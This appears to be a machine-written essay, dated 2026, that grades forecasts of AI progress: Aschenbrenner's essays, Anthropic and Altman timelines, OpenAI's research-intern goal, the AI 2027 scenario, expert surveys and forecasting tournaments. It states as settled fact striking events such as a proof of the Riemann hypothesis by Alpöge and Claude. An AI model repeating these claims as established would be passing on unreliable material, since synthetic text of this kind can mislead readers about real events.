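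Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays predicted AGI by 2027, in the form of a drop-in remote worker that might bring a jump in value. That deadline is still about a year away. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as the essays, grades eight of his major predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, his expectation that open-source models would fade. It also specifies what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later. Programmers already get some of the value of a drop-in worker from agents that still need supervision, which counts against a large jump even if he is right about 2027.

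Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, included a timeline in which Claude first assists, then collaborates in 2025, and pioneers in 2027. The Decoder reported that Anthropic expected Claude to find "breakthrough solutions" in 2027. The Riemann proof, which outsiders could check, arguably fulfilled that forecast early, at least in mathematics.

The forecast's middle stage, collaboration, could hardly have been wrong, because Anthropic was already calling Claude Code "an active collaborator" in the same announcement. Anthropic said it could edit files, run tests and use command-line tools, though those are mostly jobs for a tool. If collaborating means working alone for hours, the evidence is mixed. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 could code for seven hours straight, but on METR's tasks, even Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The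 timeline also doesn't show how sharply one stage should give way to the next, so we can't check whether it got that right.

In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". OpenAI's unit distance result fulfilled this forecast in May 2026, and mathematicians outside the company confirmed that the result was important. But when the essay appeared, Mowshowitz pointed out that judging such forecasts depends heavily on how one reads their terms. A lenient judge might have counted a minor new lemma in 2025 as a novel insight. Altman also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, which would not be wrong even if no such robots arrived.

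He wrote that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve". This is true of any steady exponential. If ability doubles every year, the coming year always adds twice as much as the last one, so feeling that upheaval is imminent is not evidence against his claim. By July 2026, he was telling a podcast "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment", according to Fortune. A year earlier, he had written that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He gave no measure that could show which description is right.

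Karpathy erred in the other direction. In October 2025, he told Patel that agents good enough to work like an employee or intern were about a decade away. By his own account, coding agents began to work two months later. His forecast covered much more than coding, so it may still prove right, but it was a poor guide to programming that winter. Since the new models were only moderately better, he may have judged their ability correctly but misjudged how much ability agents needed before people would use them.

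### The research intern

In October 2025, Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that "according to our measurements" it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

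In mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organization. Before June, they had worked less than people did. But this figure measures running time, so a researcher who leaves six agents running for four hours adds three agent-workdays, even if she throws away everything they produce.

Success rates are a closer measure of what the goal requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge sessions, left out those with an uncertain outcome, and found that success generally rose between January and July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also much shorter than the few days in the definition. Human interns need steering too, so this doesn't show that OpenAI missed its goal. Whether OpenAI met it depends on how much steering an intern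 may need, and the definition sets no limit.

Even a clear success would be weak evidence of partnership, because an AI that does well-defined tasks under direction is still acting largely as a tool. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens the agents produced, although this measure understates the role of planning, since a one-line plan can lead to thousands of lines of code.

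Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had apparently begun taking their questions to agents instead of colleagues, which is the one hint of a different relationship with AI.

### Grading a scenario

In April 2025, a small group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. It also forecasts the shift from tool to thinking partner, with AIs that "could follow specific instructions" in 2024 and "function more like employees" in 2025.

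*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, calls this passage fairly accurate. It cites Claude Code's annualized revenue of over $500 million and a more than tenfold rise in usage in three months. These figures show that people valued the product, but not whether it was a thinking partner or just a very good tool.

For predictions with numbers, the group estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. If $s(t)$ is the level the scenario reaches after *t* months and $r(t)$ is the real level, a pure error of date looks like

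$$r(t)=s(kt)$$

where *k* is the pace. At a pace of 0.75, something due in month 12 happens in month 16. If one value of *k* fits every measure, the scenario had the right shape and only its dates were wrong.

No single number summarizes how well the forecasts did. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

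The group was furthest off on *uplift*, how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their estimate of the level of uplift, not its growth rate. They had written the scenario before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and had assumed too large a speed-up at the start.

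Overall, the group put the pace for 2025 at about 65%. Counting each prediction equally, instead of averaging by category, would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central.

In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. It also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had come in low, so part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The group considers its forecast of how much the public would care about AI its biggest error.

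In the update, the group also clarifies that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it makes the dates harder to refute. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. If a milestone comes late, someone will have to work out how much of the delay such pauses caused.

### Panels and surveys

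Broader panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked experts and superforecasters about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models later scored significantly higher than both groups had expected on three tests, including MMLU. Superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

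A newer panel may also be underestimating progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching that from the 1.5-hour horizon at the start of the survey would take about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months even at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. The experts must either have expected a severe slowdown or not have made this calculation.

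The panel is much further from agreeing that AGI exists. For this question, AGI means a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it comes. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Because the panel also decides when AGI has arrived, its members are forecasting their own future opinions.

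Forecast dates can move later even while test scores rise. In 2025 this happened to forecasts of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The AI Futures Project's timelines also grew longer that year, then shortened again in 2026. A forecaster may see that scores are rising quickly and still decide that the tests measure less of what matters than she thought.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* directly compares test scores with effects on the world. It scores the forecasts of 421 respondents to one survey, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

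| What they forecast | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
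| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters got revenue wrong partly because they started from an outdated figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. They predicted test scores more accurately, and those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them sooner. Being right about next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the larger change.

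### Too slow on tests, too fast on work?

Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as quickly as optimists about the pace of AI progress predict, but more useful only as quickly as sceptics predict. If so, we would expect sceptics to underestimate test scores and optimists to predict changes to work too early.

The experts and superforecasters of 2022 predicted slower progress on tests than occurred, the newsletter's readers were close on average, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred. The size and direction of the error depended on who was forecasting, and perhaps on the year, since forecasters had seen several surprises by 2025.

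Forecasts of changes in work don't follow this pattern, because they erred in both directions. Licklider expected partnership too soon, and the AI Futures Project expected too much uplift. But Karpathy was too pessimistic about coding agents, and even a group of unusually optimistic forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Revenue and time saved can differ because firms may pay for AI to do work that nobody would otherwise have done, which a study of how long existing tasks take won't count.

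Errors of shape are harder to find, because few forecasters committed themselves to one.

| Forecast | Shape it implied | Result on date | Result on shape | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1960 | A long partnership, then machines alone | Decades too early | Open | Nobody in particular |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A possible jump in value | Due in 2027 | Some value came before the jump | Outsiders |
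| Anthropic, February 2025 | Three stages | Breakthroughs came early in mathematics | Too vague | Outsiders for the proof |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Faster and faster progress | Somewhat too early | Parts moved at different speeds | Its own authors |
| Altman, June 2025 | One smooth curve | Right about new insights | Too vague | Mathematicians for the insights |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Slow work over a decade | Too late for coding | He later reported a jump | Karpathy |
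| OpenAI, October 2025 | None stated | Met on its own measure | Can't be graded | OpenAI |
| Expert panel, 2026 | None stated | AGI not due for decades | Can't be graded | The panel |

Only *AI 2027* gave enough numbers over time to check its predicted trajectory in detail. The other forecasts could be right about a date whether the change came gradually or suddenly.

### Who grades and who is remembered

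Developers often judge whether they have met their own goals. OpenAI defined "intern" and chose the data and the classifier, and customers and investors will like the result. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay around the same time about the growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down.

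Forecasters who grade themselves aren't always lenient. The AI Futures Project, for example, chose the lower of its possible grades. In newer work, it uses uplift, revenue and time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The forecasters are somewhat reassured that all three methods give similar dates. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the same three people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. For uplift, they also drew on surveys of Anthropic's staff, a kind of evidence that METR considers weak.

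Successful forecasts are also easier to remember. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted what AI would be like up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than predicted, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't appear. The forecast was impressive, but that is why people still discuss it. If 1,000 people each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right and look like a skilled forecaster.

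The State of AI Report, an annual review, also grades its own forecasts, but its record is complete and less flattering. Of the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

Like exact-match scoring, marking forecasts only true or false gives no credit for being close. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of other people's forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2025. The verdict of "False" is correct, but Alpöge and Claude announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than 11 months after the deadline. The forecaster had the wrong company, left out the human and was too early, but came much closer than someone who expected it to take until 2050.

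### A forecast about forecasting

Forecasting is a kind of thinking that AI might share with people. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a podcast disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, said it would take 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen said one or two.

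Cowen's forecast was much closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still took the top four individual places.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people who extrapolated past trends had expected AI to win in 2026 or 2027. Their date looks about right, but the tournament scores don't show a steady trend. The bots trailed by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and one in spring 2026. These results are noisy, so the sudden catch-up may be partly luck.

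The analyst wants to know how many customers would stay if her firm changed its contracts. An assistant that could answer such conditional questions well would be much more useful to her than one that only predicts next month's departures. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected this ability to improve gradually rather than appear suddenly once AI understood the idea. They are building a test that should show within months how good AI is at it now. Repeating the test on later models would show whether the improvement is gradual, as they expected.
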